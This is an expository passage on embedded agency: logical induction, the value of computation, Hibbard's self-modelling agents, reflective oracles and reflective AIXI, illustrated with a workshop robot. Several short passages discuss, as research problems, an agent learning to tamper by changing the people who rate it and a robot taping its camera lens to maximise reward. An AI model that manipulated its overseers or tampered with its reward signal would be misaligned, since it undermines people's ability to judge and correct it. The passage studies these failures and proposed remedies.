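An agent that can't run every computation in time needs probabilities for the results. Its uncertainty about them is called logical uncertainty, and standard probability theory doesn't allow for it. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the problem with a computer whose program we know. We may be unsure of its output because its input depends on a coin toss we didn't see, or because the program works out whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even and we haven't done the calculation. The second uncertainty is logical, and we can resolve it just by thinking, whereas we would have to look at the coin to resolve the first.

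The laws of probability require that if *A* implies *B*, then *P*(*A*) ≤ *P*(*B*). Suppose the 87,653rd digit is in fact a 7. This is a truth of arithmetic, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies it, and a coherent agent must be at least as sure of the digit as it is that 1 + 1 = 2. By the same reasoning it gives probability 1 to every logical truth. Now let *e* be the result of some calculation. Since *P*(*e*) = 1, Bayes' rule gives

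$$P(h\mid e)=\frac{P(e\mid h)\,P(h)}{P(e)}=\frac{1\times P(h)}{1}=P(h)$$

for every hypothesis *h* that the agent considers possible. No calculation ever changes its beliefs.

An agent that breaks this rule is open to a Dutch book, a set of bets that is certain to lose. If the robot gives a probability of 0.1 to the digit being a 7, it will sell a ticket for 0.10 that pays 1 if it is. A bookmaker who has calculated that the digit is a 7 buys the ticket and gains 0.90 without risk. The philosopher Ellery Eells observed in 1990 that the bookmaker needs only one logical fact that the agent doesn't know. It seems unfair to call the robot irrational for this when it has just had less time to calculate.

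Demski and Garrabrant explain why it doesn't work to start an agent with incoherent probabilities and have it update them by Bayes' rule whenever it proves something. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem implies that no computable set of probabilities can agree with all the consequences of a rich enough theory. A computable prior over mathematics therefore has no grain of truth, and the agent's beliefs may swing wildly as it proves more theorems.

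Logical uncertainty also interferes with learning about the physical world. Suppose the robot has a hypothesis about the vibrations in the workshop floor but needs a month to calculate what the hypothesis predicts. When the floor shakes, the robot doesn't know how probable the shaking was under the hypothesis, so it can't apply Bayes' rule.

### Good, Hacking and Gaifman

The statistician I. J. Good recognised in 1950 that coherence requires logical omniscience, and proposed a weaker condition that a limited reasoner could meet. He later used the term "dynamic probability" for a probability that changes through thinking alone. In chess, for example, players can see the whole position, but analysis still changes their estimates of who will win.

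The philosopher Ian Hacking suggested in 1967 that *P*(*A*) ≤ *P*(*B*) should apply only once the agent has proved that *A* implies *B*. Under this rule, the robot may give the digit a probability of 0.1 until it has done the calculation. But the rule would equally allow 0.9, and Garrabrant and colleagues object that it doesn't settle what the probability should be in the meantime.

In 1964 the logician Haim Gaifman proposed two conditions for an agent that can reason without limit. Its probabilities should converge to a single distribution over all the consistent ways of making sentences true or false. It should also become certain of a true general claim, such as "every number of this form is prime", as it checks all the examples. Garrabrant and colleagues report that no computable method can satisfy both conditions. Their own method, logical induction, satisfies the first in the limit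 and gives up the second.

### Sentences as shares

Logical induction treats an agent's beliefs as prices in a market. A share in a mathematical sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. If the agent prices a share at 70 cents on day *n*, its probability for the sentence that day is 0.7, and it must buy or sell at that price. Meanwhile, a slow deductive process outputs a few more theorems each day. On day *n*, for example, it might output every theorem of arithmetic with a proof of at most *n* characters.

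A trader is a program that looks for mistakes in the prices. Its inputs are the day's number and all the prices so far, and its output is what to buy and sell. It must be efficient, meaning that on day *n* it computes its strategy in a number of steps that is at most some polynomial in *n*, such as *n*² or *n*¹⁰.

Suppose the market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents every day, and a trader buys one share a day. If the theorem appears on day 10, the trader has risked at most $5. From then on it pays 50 cents a day for shares that are certainly worth $1, so its profit grows without limit. This trader exploits the market. In general, a trader exploits the market if the set

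$$\Big\{\,\mathbb{W}\Big(\sum_{i\le n}T_i(\overline{\mathbb{P}})\Big)\ :\ n\ge 1,\ \mathbb{W}\in\mathcal{PC}(D_n)\Big\}$$

has a lower bound but no upper bound. Here *T*ᵢ is the trader's strategy on day *i*, and ℙ̄ is the sequence of prices. *D*ₙ contains the theorems published by day *n*. A world 𝕎 marks every sentence as true or false, and 𝒫𝒞(*D*ₙ) contains the worlds that fit those theorems according to the truth tables for "and", "or" and "not". The set therefore lists everything the trader's holdings could be worth, on any day, in any world that deduction had not yet ruled out.

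The logical induction criterion is that no efficient trader exploits the market. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) describes this as ruling out unbounded profits from finite risk tolerance. The criterion is weaker than a ban on Dutch books. A bookmaker who knows one more digit of π than the robot can still win a bet, but no efficient strategy can win without limit.

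A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever prove. Suppose arithmetic proves "*A* or *B*" but neither *A* nor *B* on its own. A trader buys ten shares of *A* at 20 cents and ten of *B* at 30 cents, for a total of $5. Once the process publishes "*A* or *B*", the shares are worth at least $10 in every remaining world. To prevent this kind of exploitation, prices have to be consistent with the logical relations between sentences as well as with individual theorems.

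### How the algorithm sets its prices

Prices are hard to set because they depend on the trades, which depend on the prices. Consider the sentence "this sentence's price today is below 50 cents". If the price is below 50 cents, the sentence is true, so a share in it is worth $1 and everybody should buy. If the price is 50 cents or more, the sentence is false, so the share is worth nothing and everybody should sell. A trader that switched abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents would leave the market with no stable price. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require each trader's orders to change continuously with the prices, so a trader that buys at one price and sells at another must do neither at some price in between.

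Their algorithm does the following each day:

1. It takes the first *n* efficient traders from a list of all of them, and scales down their trades so that none can lose more than a fixed budget.
2. It combines them into a single trading firm, giving trader number *k* with budget *b* a weight of 2^(−*k*−*b*).
3. It searches for prices at which the firm would gain at most 2^(−*n*) dollars that day in any world.

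Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that the search succeeds, because the orders are continuous. The firm's total gain never reaches 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1 dollar. If some trader could make unlimited profits with limited risk, the firm would too, because it always holds a fixed fraction of that trader's position. So no efficient trader can exploit these prices.

### A distant digit of π

In a sequence of sentences of the form "the *d*ₙth digit of π is a 7", the positions *d*ₙ can grow so fast that nobody can compute the digit by day *n*. Whether each sentence is true is already determined, but the market has to price it long before anyone can prove or disprove it. If the price stayed at 15 cents, a trader could sell one share of each sentence. For every hundred shares, the trader would take in $15 and eventually pay out about $10, as long as about a tenth of the digits are 7s. The price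 therefore can't stay at 15 cents, and it can't stay at 5 cents either, because a trader could then profit by buying.

The price provably approaches 10 cents if the digits are pseudorandom for the market, meaning that no efficient method, even one that uses the market's own prices, can pick out an infinite subset of the sentences in which 7s turn up at a rate other than 10%. The theorem assumes this about π without proving it. If a trader found a pattern, the prices would have to reflect it. Each individual sentence's price eventually moves to $0 or $1, once the deductive process finds the digit.

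The market can learn a pattern before deduction confirms it. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but no single proof covers every input, and the result for input *n* takes far more than *n* days to compute. Each sentence "the output for *n* is 0, 1 or 2" is provable, if only by running the program. The price of the *n*th sentence on day *n* still approaches $1 as *n* grows, because otherwise a trader could keep profiting by buying these shares cheaply and waiting for the results. Even if the market can't predict which output will come, its prices for the three add up to nearly $1. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the market to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who could come to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved claims after checking enough of them.

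The workshop robot could use such prices for its own slow computations. If its planning program always returns one of four commands, the robot can learn this without finishing a run, even if the exact command is irreducible in Wolfram's sense. But the guarantees apply in the long run, over a whole sequence of sentences. They don't fix the price on any given day of a single sentence about the 87,653rd digit or what the robot will do on Friday.

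### What the market knows about itself

The market's algorithm is a program, so mathematical sentences can describe its prices, including today's. For each sentence φₙ in a sequence, there is a second sentence, "the price of φₙ on day *n* is between 0.6 and 0.8". The market learns to price this second sentence close to $1 when it is true and close to $0 when it is false. The result needs a small margin, shrinking over time, at the two boundaries because continuous traders can't react to arbitrarily small differences in price.

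That margin also lets the market handle paradoxes. Let χₙ be the sentence "the price of χₙ on day *n* is below 0.8". The predictor that had to answer "left" or "right" was bound to be wrong about a robot that did the opposite, but the market only has to give a number. Its prices for χₙ converge to 0.8, so closely that no efficient trader can tell which side of 0.8 the exact price will fall on, and the sentences look true about 80% of the time.

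Garrabrant and colleagues ask the reader to imagine that a friend with a very precise brain scanner asks how likely it is that, at ten tomorrow morning, you will give this very claim a probability below 80%. If you become confident that the claim is true, it becomes false, and vice versa. Your probability ends up so close to 80% that you can't tell whether the scanner will show it to be below. For an agent that is always ready to defy a prediction, a well-calibrated probability is possible even though a correct yes-or-no answer is not, but that probability is little help in planning for any particular morning.

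The market also comes to trust its later prices. For any later day *f*(*n*), fixed by a suitable computable rule, its current price matches the price it expects to set then:

$$\mathbb{P}_n(\phi_n)\approx\mathbb{E}_n\big[\mathbb{P}_{f(n)}(\phi_n)\big]$$

Here 𝔼ₙ is the market's expectation on day *n*, and the two sides get closer as *n* increases. If the robot expected today that further thought would raise its probability of a plan's success from 0.5 to 0.7 on average, it should have raised that probability already.

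A stronger result, which Garrabrant and colleagues call self-trust, is roughly

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{now}}\big[\phi\mid\mathbb{P}_{\text{later}}(\phi)>p\big]\gtrsim p$$

Suppose the robot currently thinks a plan unlikely to work. On the assumption that it will later give the plan more than 95%, it already gives the plan at least about 95%, and it doesn't need to know what argument will persuade it. This is the kind of trust in the driving example, and it is hard to get from proofs. The self-improving agents of Fallenstein and Soares risked inconsistency if they trusted their successors' reasoning too much. The market can have this trust because its trust is approximate, and it also allows exceptions. If φ is "my later probability for φ is below 0.5", then on the assumption that the later probability is exactly 0.5, φ is false, so the market gives it a probability near 0 instead of 0.5.

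These results don't account for damage to an embedded agent's computer. The later price ℙ_later is the value of a mathematical function, so nothing that happens in the workshop can alter it. The theorem applies to the robot's later beliefs only if its computer goes on running the algorithm correctly. A robot that trusts its later reasoning therefore still has to find out whether its computer will be able to do that reasoning.

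### Running time, and why it isn't a decision theory

The algorithm is computable but far too slow to be practical. It finds its prices by trying one set after another, and it must account for more traders every day. Garrabrant and colleagues don't give a definite running time, because it depends on how one lists the traders and the candidate prices. They expect that if the algorithm spends less time on each day's prices, the prices will take more days to become accurate.

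The market's prices converge, but in any implementation, no program can compute in general when they have got close to their limits. Suppose a program could compute, for every provable sentence and every level below $1, such as 99 cents, a day after which the sentence's price would always be above that level. We could then decide whether a given sentence φ is provable by searching for a proof while watching its price. If φ is provable, the search finds a proof. If it isn't, its price settles somewhere below $1, so on some day it is below a level it would have passed by then if φ were provable. But this is impossible, because no program can decide provability in general.

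Logical induction also leaves most of the robot's problem unsolved. It has no actions or utilities, and Garrabrant and colleagues say it is not a decision-making algorithm because it does not "think about what to think about". If the robot needs to know within a minute whether a plan will work, the algorithm will not prioritize that question.

Adding a rule such as "take the action with the highest expected utility at current prices" brings back the five-and-ten problem. To evaluate taking the ten, the agent needs a price for "I get ten dollars" conditional on taking the ten. Bets on this conditional are called off if the agent doesn't take the ten, so if it never does, no trader can profit by correcting the price, however absurd it is.

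### What a computation is worth

An agent choosing what to think about must compare the benefit of a computation with the reward it gives up to run it. Suppose the robot has a plan for carrying bolts by a new route past the press. Its reward is 10 if the plan works and 0 if it fails, because failure would put the robot's computer in the press. The robot gives the plan a 70% chance of working. Its safe routine has a reward of 6. Simulating the plan first would reduce the robot's reward by 1.2 but show for certain whether the plan would work.

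If the robot acts on its guess, it chooses the plan and expects 0.7 × 10 = 7. If it simulates first, it follows the plan when the simulation succeeds and the safe routine when it fails:

$$0.7\times10+0.3\times6-1.2=7.6$$

The simulation is worth running because it yields a net gain of 0.6. The gain comes from the 30% of cases in which the result would change the robot's choice. If the robot were 90% sure of the plan, it would expect 9 by acting at once and only 8.4 by simulating first. With these payoffs, the simulation is worth running only when the robot is between 30% and 80% sure of the plan.

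A coherent agent never has a reason to run such a simulation. If the plan's result follows from what the agent already knows about the workshop, the agent already assigns success a probability of 0 or 1, so it would lose 1.2 by running the simulation and gain no new information. Leonard Savage saw in 1967 that probability theory needed to be extended to account for the resources that thinking uses. Garrabrant and colleagues list accounting for these resources among the properties that a good theory of logical uncertainty should have, and acknowledge that logical induction lacks this property.

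Comparing 7 with 7.6 is itself a computation. Suppose that making the comparison lowers the robot's expected value by 0.1, from 7.6 to 7.5. This is still better than 7, but to know that the comparison would be worth making, the robot would have needed another calculation, which would take away a further 0.1. Six such calculations use up the whole gain of 0.6, and before each one the robot could make another to check whether it is worthwhile. The robot therefore has to start with a rule that it follows without first calculating whether to follow it.

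Designers can supply a rule such as "simulate if the probability is between 0.3 and 0.8", which takes the robot almost no computation to apply because the designers have already done the arithmetic. Russell's bounded optimality takes this general approach. In 1991 Russell and Eric Wefald proposed a quick-to-compute estimate for an agent to use while it runs, which values the next computation as if the agent were going to act immediately afterwards. This can make the agent stop computing too soon when two computations are useful together but neither would change its decision alone.

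The example also assumes that the robot makes no further decisions after starting the plan. If it does make more, an exact simulation must include the robot's own program making those decisions, perhaps by running more simulations. The robot then risks the loop in which a decision has to contain itself.

### Learning what more computing would bring

Hibbard (2015), in *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption*, points out that an agent with a slow computer can't work out what it would do with a fast one, because it would have to simulate the fast computer and the simulation would be too slow to keep up with events in the world. The agent might instead learn from experience how much better it does when it has more computing power.

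Hibbard's agent looks back over its record. At time *t*, it calculates for each earlier step *i* how well things went from then on:

$$ov_t(i)=\mathrm{discrete}\left(\frac{\sum_{j=i}^{t}\gamma^{\,j-i}\,u(h_j)}{1-\gamma^{\,t-i+1}}\right)$$

Here *h*ⱼ is the history up to step *j*, *u* is the utility function and γ is the discount factor. The function "discrete" rounds the result to one of a finite list of values. The division scales each sum up to what an endless record would give, so that short and long records can be compared. If the workshop robot has earned 0.6 on each of three steps, the sum is 0.6 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81) = 1.626. Dividing by 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271 gives 6, the value of working honestly forever.

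The agent adds these past values to its observations and looks for the most probable program that explains the expanded record. Since that program has to account for the values as well as the camera images, it becomes a model of the world and of the agent together. To choose an action, the agent uses the model to predict the value that would follow each one, and takes the action with the highest prediction:

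$$v(h_ta)=\sum_{r}\rho\big(ov_t(t+1)=r\mid h'_ta\big)\,r$$

Here *h′*ₜ is the record with the past values added, and *r* runs over the possible values. Unlike AIXI's formula, this one has no "max" for future steps. The agent compares only its possible next actions, so it assumes nothing about the form it will have later, and its model can learn that some actions change what the agent can do.

Hibbard gives the example of chess, where Diogo Ferreira found an approximate relation between how many moves ahead a program searches and how well it plays. This relation can be used to estimate the strength of a deeper program before building it. The workshop robot could similarly use its record to estimate the value of a faster processor, without simulating its faster self. Suppose the robot has recorded values of about 4, 5 and 6 with processors of speed 1, 2 and 4. A model that adds 1 for each doubling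 predicts 7 at speed 8. If fitting the new processor takes one step, during which the robot gets no reward, the upgrade has a value of 0.9 × 7 = 6.3. This is more than 6, so the robot installs it. If running a simulation counts as an action, the robot could also learn from its record when simulating has been worthwhile, without starting the regress of calculations about calculations.

Because the agent learns which actions have preceded high values, it may also learn to tamper. Hibbard is particularly concerned that it may change the people whose judgement determines its utility. His remedy compares how people before and after an action would rate the same history. Suppose the robot's owners would have rated a week's work at 6, but after the robot changes them, they rate the same week at 8. The difference of 2 comes from the change in the owners, so under the strictest of his three tests,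 the robot records a value of 0 for that action. Whether this prevents future manipulation depends on how well the model generalises from past cases. Hibbard finds it hard to imagine a proof that it would, and suggests relying on statistical confidence instead.

*World-models containing self-models*, a forum discussion, examines a closely related proposal. In its example, one action brings a fairly large reward but forces the agent to do nothing for the rest of the episode. An ordinary model predicts the next state from the present state and a chosen action, so it never represents the loss of choice, and the agent keeps planning as if it could act freely. The proposed remedy is a second model that predicts the next state from the present state alone, and so has to learn implicitly what the agent will actually do.

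One objection in the discussion is that such a model predicts the agent's behaviour without representing the program that causes it. Suppose a fault in the robot's code will make it drop its tools when it counts its ten-thousandth bolt. The record of the first 9,999 bolts contains no sign of the fault, though anyone who read the code might see it. The objection also applies to Hibbard's agent, which learns about itself from its record. Its forecast for a faster processor is accurate only if the trend in that record continues.

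Another objection is that a hypothesis about the agent would have to predict a computation far larger than any the agent gives its hypotheses time to run. The same mismatch in size kept AIXI*tl* out of its own hypotheses. Hibbard answers that there is no circularity, since an agent with limited experience and resources learns only an approximate model of itself. This reply seems fair, but it doesn't explain when a small model can be trusted to predict a large computation. The proposer in the forum discussion came to agree that this was the root of the difficulty and a problem of logical uncertainty.

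Hibbard expects his agent to learn from other agents too, because the shortest explanation of the record will treat their improvements and the agent's own alike. The robot must watch another machine to learn about being crushed by the press, because its record of past values covers only steps that its computer survived.

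## Reflective oracles: predictors that can answer questions about themselves

AIXI has no accurate hypothesis for a world that contains another AIXI, because AIXI's choices are harder to compute than any environment it considers. Making the agent more powerful doesn't remove this obstacle. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) illustrates it with matching pennies, a game in which two players each choose heads or tails. The first player wins if the choices match; otherwise the second wins. Suppose both players are deterministic programs with unlimited computing time, and each has the other's source code. They can't both predict correctly, because whichever player is about to lose would change its choice. A player with a halting oracle, a hypothetical device that determines whether any ordinary program will stop, could predict ordinary programs but not, in general,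 an opponent that also has a halting oracle.

A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that may consult the same oracle. It avoids contradictions by answering some of these questions at random.

### What the oracle must answer

A query consists of a program *T*, an input *x* and a fraction *p*. It asks whether *T*, given *x*, outputs 1 with a probability greater than *p*. The program may toss coins and may query the oracle while it runs. Leike and colleagues call an oracle *O* reflective if it satisfies two conditions for every query:

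$$\lambda_T^O(1\mid x)>p\ \Rightarrow\ O(T,x,p)=1$$

$$\lambda_T^O(0\mid x)>1-p\ \Rightarrow\ O(T,x,p)=0$$

Here λ is the probability that *T* outputs the given digit when it runs with the oracle, and *O*(*T*, *x*, *p*) is the probability that the oracle answers 1. If neither condition applies, the oracle may answer 1 with any probability. Each call produces a new random answer.

Suppose a program outputs 1 with probability 0.5, outputs 0 with probability 0.3, and otherwise runs forever. The oracle must answer 1 whenever *p* is below 0.5 and 0 whenever *p* is above 0.7. For *p* from 0.5 to 0.7, either answer is allowed. If the program always stops, this range shrinks to a single point.

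*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) uses a stricter definition. The oracle must pick one point in the free range, say 0.6, and answer 1 below it and 0 above it. It may randomise only at that point. In effect, the oracle treats the program as if it always stopped and output 1 with probability 0.6.

### A program that does the opposite

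Let *T* be a program that asks the oracle whether *T* outputs 1 with a probability above 0.5, and then does the opposite. It outputs 0 if the answer is 1, and 1 if the answer is 0. If the oracle answers 1 with probability *q*, then *T* outputs 1 with probability 1 − *q*. There are three cases:

1. If *q* is below 0.5, *T* outputs 1 with a probability above 0.5. The oracle must then always answer 1, so *q* would have to be 1.
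2. If *q* is above 0.5, *T* outputs 1 with a probability below 0.5. The oracle must then always answer 0, so *q* would have to be 0.
3. If *q* is exactly 0.5, *T* outputs 1 with a probability of exactly 0.5. Neither condition applies, so the oracle may toss a fair coin.

Only the third case is consistent, so every reflective oracle answers this query with a fair coin toss. If the program asked about 0.8 instead, the oracle would have to answer 1 on 20% of calls, and the program would output 1 on 80% of runs. Logical induction also reached a probability of 0.8 for a sentence defined to be true exactly when its own probability is below 0.8.

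A robot that defies its predictor can therefore learn from the oracle that it goes left half the time, but not which way it will go on this occasion. That depends on a coin toss, and asking again only produces another toss.

### Why consistent answers exist

The oracle must be consistent about every program at once, including programs that ask about each other. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that such an oracle exists. They start with an arbitrary guess, which gives each query a probability that the oracle answers 1 and each program a probability that it outputs 1. They then revise the guess as follows:

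- For a query, the new probability is 1 if the guess for the program is above *p*, and 0 if it is below *p*. If the two are equal, any probability is allowed.
- For a program, the new probability depends on its first step. After an ordinary step, it is the old guess for the program in its next state. After a coin toss or an oracle call, it is the weighted average of the old guesses for the states that could follow.

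A guess that this revision can leave unchanged describes a reflective oracle. For the program that does the opposite, the revision changes every *q* below 0.5 to 1 and every *q* above 0.5 to 0, and it allows any value at 0.5. Only *q* = 0.5 can therefore stay unchanged. On a graph of the new *q* against the old one, this is the point where the line of equal values crosses the vertical edge of a step. If the oracle couldn't randomise, the graph would have a gap instead of that edge, and no guess would stay unchanged.

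For infinitely many queries, an extension of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that some guess can be left unchanged by revision. This extension is related to the Brouwer theorem that guarantees prices in logical induction. Kakutani's extension requires every guess to have at least one permitted revision. Any mixture of two permitted revisions must also be permitted, as must the limit of any sequence of them. The proof shows that a reflective oracle exists but gives no method for finding one.

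### Choosing with a single question

An agent with two options can use the oracle to find the better one. Let *U*(*a*) and *U*(*b*) be the expected utilities of its options, on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent writes a program *E* that outputs 1 with probability

$$\frac{U(a)-U(b)+1}{2}$$

and asks whether this probability is above 1/2. If the answer is 1, it chooses *a*, and otherwise *b*. Suppose one route across the workshop is worth 0.6 to the robot and the other 0.5. The probability is then 0.55, so the oracle must answer 1 and the robot takes the better route. If the routes are equally good, the oracle may give either answer, and either choice is optimal.

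The program *E* may simulate a world that contains other agents of the same kind. This doesn't cause an infinite regress, because each agent makes one call to the oracle and then acts. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that such agents always play a Nash equilibrium, in which each player's strategy is a best reply to the others'. In matching pennies, each player chooses heads half the time, and the randomness comes from the oracle.

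The agent also needs a program that works out what would happen after each action, which the proof assumes it has. The oracle therefore doesn't solve the five-and-ten problem, where the difficulty was working out those consequences.

### Reflective AIXI

Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor (2015), in *Reflective Variants of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, used reflective oracles to build a version of AIXI that can reason about equally powerful agents. Leike and colleagues construct it in these steps:

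1. List every program that may toss coins and query the oracle. Each of them is a possible environment, which takes in the agent's actions and produces percepts.
2. If a program might run forever without producing the next percept, let the oracle assign the missing probability to the possible percepts.
3. Give each environment a weight and average their predictions, as AIXI does.
4. Choose the action with the highest expected reward by asking the oracle to compare the options.

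The agent can use binary search to find the probability that the oracle assigns in the second step. It asks about 0.5 first, then about 0.25 or 0.75 depending on the answer, and so on. The forum post *Single bit reflective oracles are enough* explains that an earlier version used oracles that answer questions about whole strings because an environment produces an endless stream of output. Leike and colleagues need only questions about one bit at a time, given the bits before it.

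The mixture in the third step is the output of a program that uses the oracle, so it is already on the list from the first step. The agent's policy is also a program that uses the oracle, so any computable world containing such an agent is on the list too and has positive weight. The agent therefore has a grain of truth for worlds that contain agents of its own kind, including exact copies of itself.

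But the agent is still outside its environment in one respect, because its actions are inputs to the environment, as they are for AIXI. A copy of the agent in the world is just another program. The same oracle can also support agents that predict their own actions.

### Approximating an oracle

Leike and colleagues prove that at least one reflective oracle is limit computable. They list all possible queries and search for an oracle in stages. At stage *k*, a table gives each of the first *k* queries a probability of being answered 1, in multiples of 2^(−*k*). The search runs the programs in those queries for *k* steps and rejects the table if it already breaks one of the two conditions. If the table passes, the search adds one more query and uses finer probabilities. If no extension passes, it goes back and tries another table.

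Every table has finitely many extensions, and because a reflective oracle exists, the search can always continue along some path. The entry for each query therefore settles on a final value, though no general method can determine when it has done so. The search is far too slow to use in practice. At the tenth stage, each of ten queries has 1,025 possible probabilities, which makes about 10³⁰ possible tables.

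A device that predicts programs is easier to compute than one that decides whether they halt. Leike and colleagues show that no program can use every reflective oracle to decide halting. If one could, a second program could use it to calculate the limit-computable oracle's answer about its own behaviour accurately enough to do the opposite. The second program would never randomise, so the oracle would have to answer 0 or 1 with certainty, and either answer would be wrong.

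With this oracle, reflective AIXI is limit computable without the margin of error that AIXI needed. Leike and Hutter argue that any ideal of a perfect agent should be limit computable, because otherwise researchers could not approximate it. The oracle removes both difficulties they found in AIXI. It may answer either way when two actions tie, and it fills in all missing probability, so every environment continues forever. Wyeth and Hutter call reflective AIXI an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach to embedded agency, mainly because of this result.

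### Games whose rules the players know

When several agents know the game and each other's strategies, each one's best strategy depends on the others', so the definition of a best strategy is circular. Leike and colleagues show that the oracle resolves this circularity in every computable game. The resulting strategies are best replies even in situations that never arise. The proofs for several agents are in Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016).

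It is harder for the players to learn each other's strategies. In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that Bayesian players of an infinitely repeated game eventually play almost as they would in a Nash equilibrium if their beliefs contain a grain of truth. A 2016 paper by Leike and colleagues claimed that reflective oracles meet this condition. Wyeth and colleagues, who include two of the 2016 paper's three authors, write that it didn't correctly state or prove the claim in full, and they supply a proof.

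They construct a single strategy ζ, which a program with the oracle can compute, such that for every other such strategy π

$$\zeta(\cdot)\ \ge\ c\,\pi(\cdot)$$

for some positive number *c* that depends on π. A player that expects its opponents to follow ζ therefore never gives probability zero to something they might do, and it can learn any strategy in the class. Each player must know its own payoffs and see everyone's moves. It needn't know the others' payoffs or, contrary to what the 2016 paper said, that the others are Bayesian. For any margin ε, play eventually comes close to an equilibrium in which nobody could gain more than ε by switching strategy.

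In matching pennies, if the players care about almost nothing beyond the current round, each ends up choosing heads about half the time. This is surprising because a Bayesian player always has a best reply that involves no randomness. But the player may not be able to compute that reply with the oracle, though it can compute a best reply that lets the oracle break ties.

Dean Foster and Peyton Young argued in 2001 that such convergence is impossible if a small random number changes each player's payoffs. Two actions would then almost never have exactly equal values, so rational players would never randomise, and a player that learned to predict its opponent would exploit it. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their theorem doesn't allow payoffs to vary by arbitrary real numbers. They add that the oracle can make two values exactly equal by the way it assigns the probability left over when programs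 never finish. This answers the objection mathematically, but it seems odd for the behaviour of real players to depend on this.

### Games whose rules the players don't know

A grain of truth isn't enough if players also have to learn the game. In an example by Leike and colleagues, two Bayesian agents play matching pennies without knowing that they are playing a game. One repeats heads, heads, tails, while the other always chooses heads. The first wins two-thirds of the rounds and the second wins one-third. Each could do better by changing its routine, but starts with a strong belief that any change would reduce its reward to 0 forever. Neither tests this belief, so both keep it, just as an AIXI that never jumps from the cliff never learns whether the jump would be fatal.

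The proposed solution is Thompson sampling. At intervals, an agent picks one environment at random according to its current beliefs and acts for some time as if that environment were the true one. It then updates its beliefs and picks again. Leike and colleagues prove that, if all players do this in an unknown computable game, the probability that any given player is within ε of its best reply approaches 1. The players don't need to know how many other players there are, or even that other players exist.

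In a fuller proof, Wyeth and colleagues show that the sampling strategy is computable with the oracle, as long as the agent can compute its initial weights to any desired precision and they add up to exactly 1. Each player's strategy therefore belongs to the class the others consider possible. They also allow more than two actions and different kinds of percept, which the 2016 version handled only by encoding them in binary.

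Players that learn in this way only have to do well in the situations they reach. They may also have to take risks that a Bayesian agent would avoid. If the workshop robot happens to pick an environment where the press gives a large reward, it will climb into the press.

### One oracle for everybody

All these results depend on every agent using the same oracle. Suppose two robots meet in a narrow corridor. They pass each other if both keep to their own left or both keep to their own right, and otherwise they collide. There are three equilibria: both keep left, both keep right, or both choose at random and collide half the time. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that for each equilibrium of such a game, some reflective oracle produces it. If the robots had different oracles, one might keep left while the other kept right, both expecting to pass safely, and they would collide every time.

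The oracle therefore settles in advance something that real agents would have to agree on or learn. Reflectivity requires the oracle's answers to be consistent but doesn't require them to lead to good outcomes, so the oracle that makes the robots choose at random is as acceptable as the other two. Several oracles are also acceptable for a robot that does whatever the oracle predicts. The oracle may always answer "left", always answer "right" or choose between them with equal probability.

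Wyeth and colleagues find it hard to justify assuming that separate agents in the real world share an oracle. They speculate that a shared oracle might describe people who share a culture, or parts of a single mind. The assumption makes more sense for one agent that uses the same oracle to model itself and its surroundings. They expect their convergence results to hold even if the true environment does not use an oracle, as long as that environment is in the agent's hypothesis class.

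The agents also need unlimited computing power. In *World-models containing self-models*, one participant objects that reflective oracles have no obvious equivalent for agents with limited resources. An agent with an oracle can look up the probabilities of a smarter agent's actions, but the theory doesn't explain how a real agent, which has no oracle, could reason about an agent that computes more than it does. Wyeth and Hutter say it is unclear, for similar reasons, how reflective AIXI would treat its own improvement.

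### What the oracle leaves open

A reflective oracle makes an agent's predictions consistent, whatever the agent's goal. If the workshop robot maximises the reward from its camera, the oracle would help it predict how a second robot would react to the tape, but the first robot would still tape the lens. Designers could instead define the robot's utility in terms of the bolts, and the oracle would work just as well.

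The oracle doesn't stop the robot from destroying its computer either, because reflective AIXI still plans as if it will choose an action at every future step. The oracle also removes one way AIXI could represent death, because it reassigns to percepts the missing probability that Martin and colleagues interpreted as the chance of dying. The robot can then represent death only as a world that continues without reward.

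The oracle strengthens V_V's reply to the anvil argument. In that reply, a program inside the world controls AIXI's later actions. The program could only approximate AIXI, but with a reflective oracle it can be an exact copy of the agent, choosing differently only when actions tie. The robot could then predict that crushing the copy's computer would end its work. But a hypothesis in which the robot goes on choosing after the computer is crushed predicts the same percepts until the press closes, so whether the robot avoids the press still depends on the weights it initially gave these hypotheses.

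## Agents that predict their own actions

Reflective AIXI can predict an exact copy of itself but not its own actions. Three later designs do predict their own actions. Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, in *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (2023), gave AIXI a second set of beliefs, about which policy it is running. Wyeth and Hutter studied joint AIXI, which has a single set of beliefs about the whole sequence of actions and percepts. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, also use a single set. Each hypothesis in it, which they call a "universe", contains the agent.

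| Design | What its beliefs cover | What its own actions are evidence of |
|---|---|---|
| AIXI | Environments | Nothing |
| Self-AIXI | Environments and, separately, its own policy | Its policy |
| Joint AIXI | Sequences of actions and percepts | Its policy and the world |
| Embedded Bayesian agent | Universes that contain it | Its policy and the world |

### Self-AIXI: prediction in place of planning

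AIXI plans by working through every possible course of future actions, and it starts again from scratch after each percept. The game-playing program MuZero avoids some of this repeated work by training a policy to predict the moves its search selects, then starting the next search from that policy. Self-AIXI is the extreme case of this approach.

It keeps AIXI's mixture ξ over environments and adds a mixture ζ over policies. When it takes action *a* after history *h*, it updates the weight ω of each policy π by Bayes' rule:

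$$\omega(\pi\mid ha)=\omega(\pi\mid h)\,\frac{\pi(a\mid h)}{\zeta(a\mid h)}$$

It chooses its actions by the rule

$$\pi_S(h)=\arg\max_a Q_\xi^\zeta(h,a)$$

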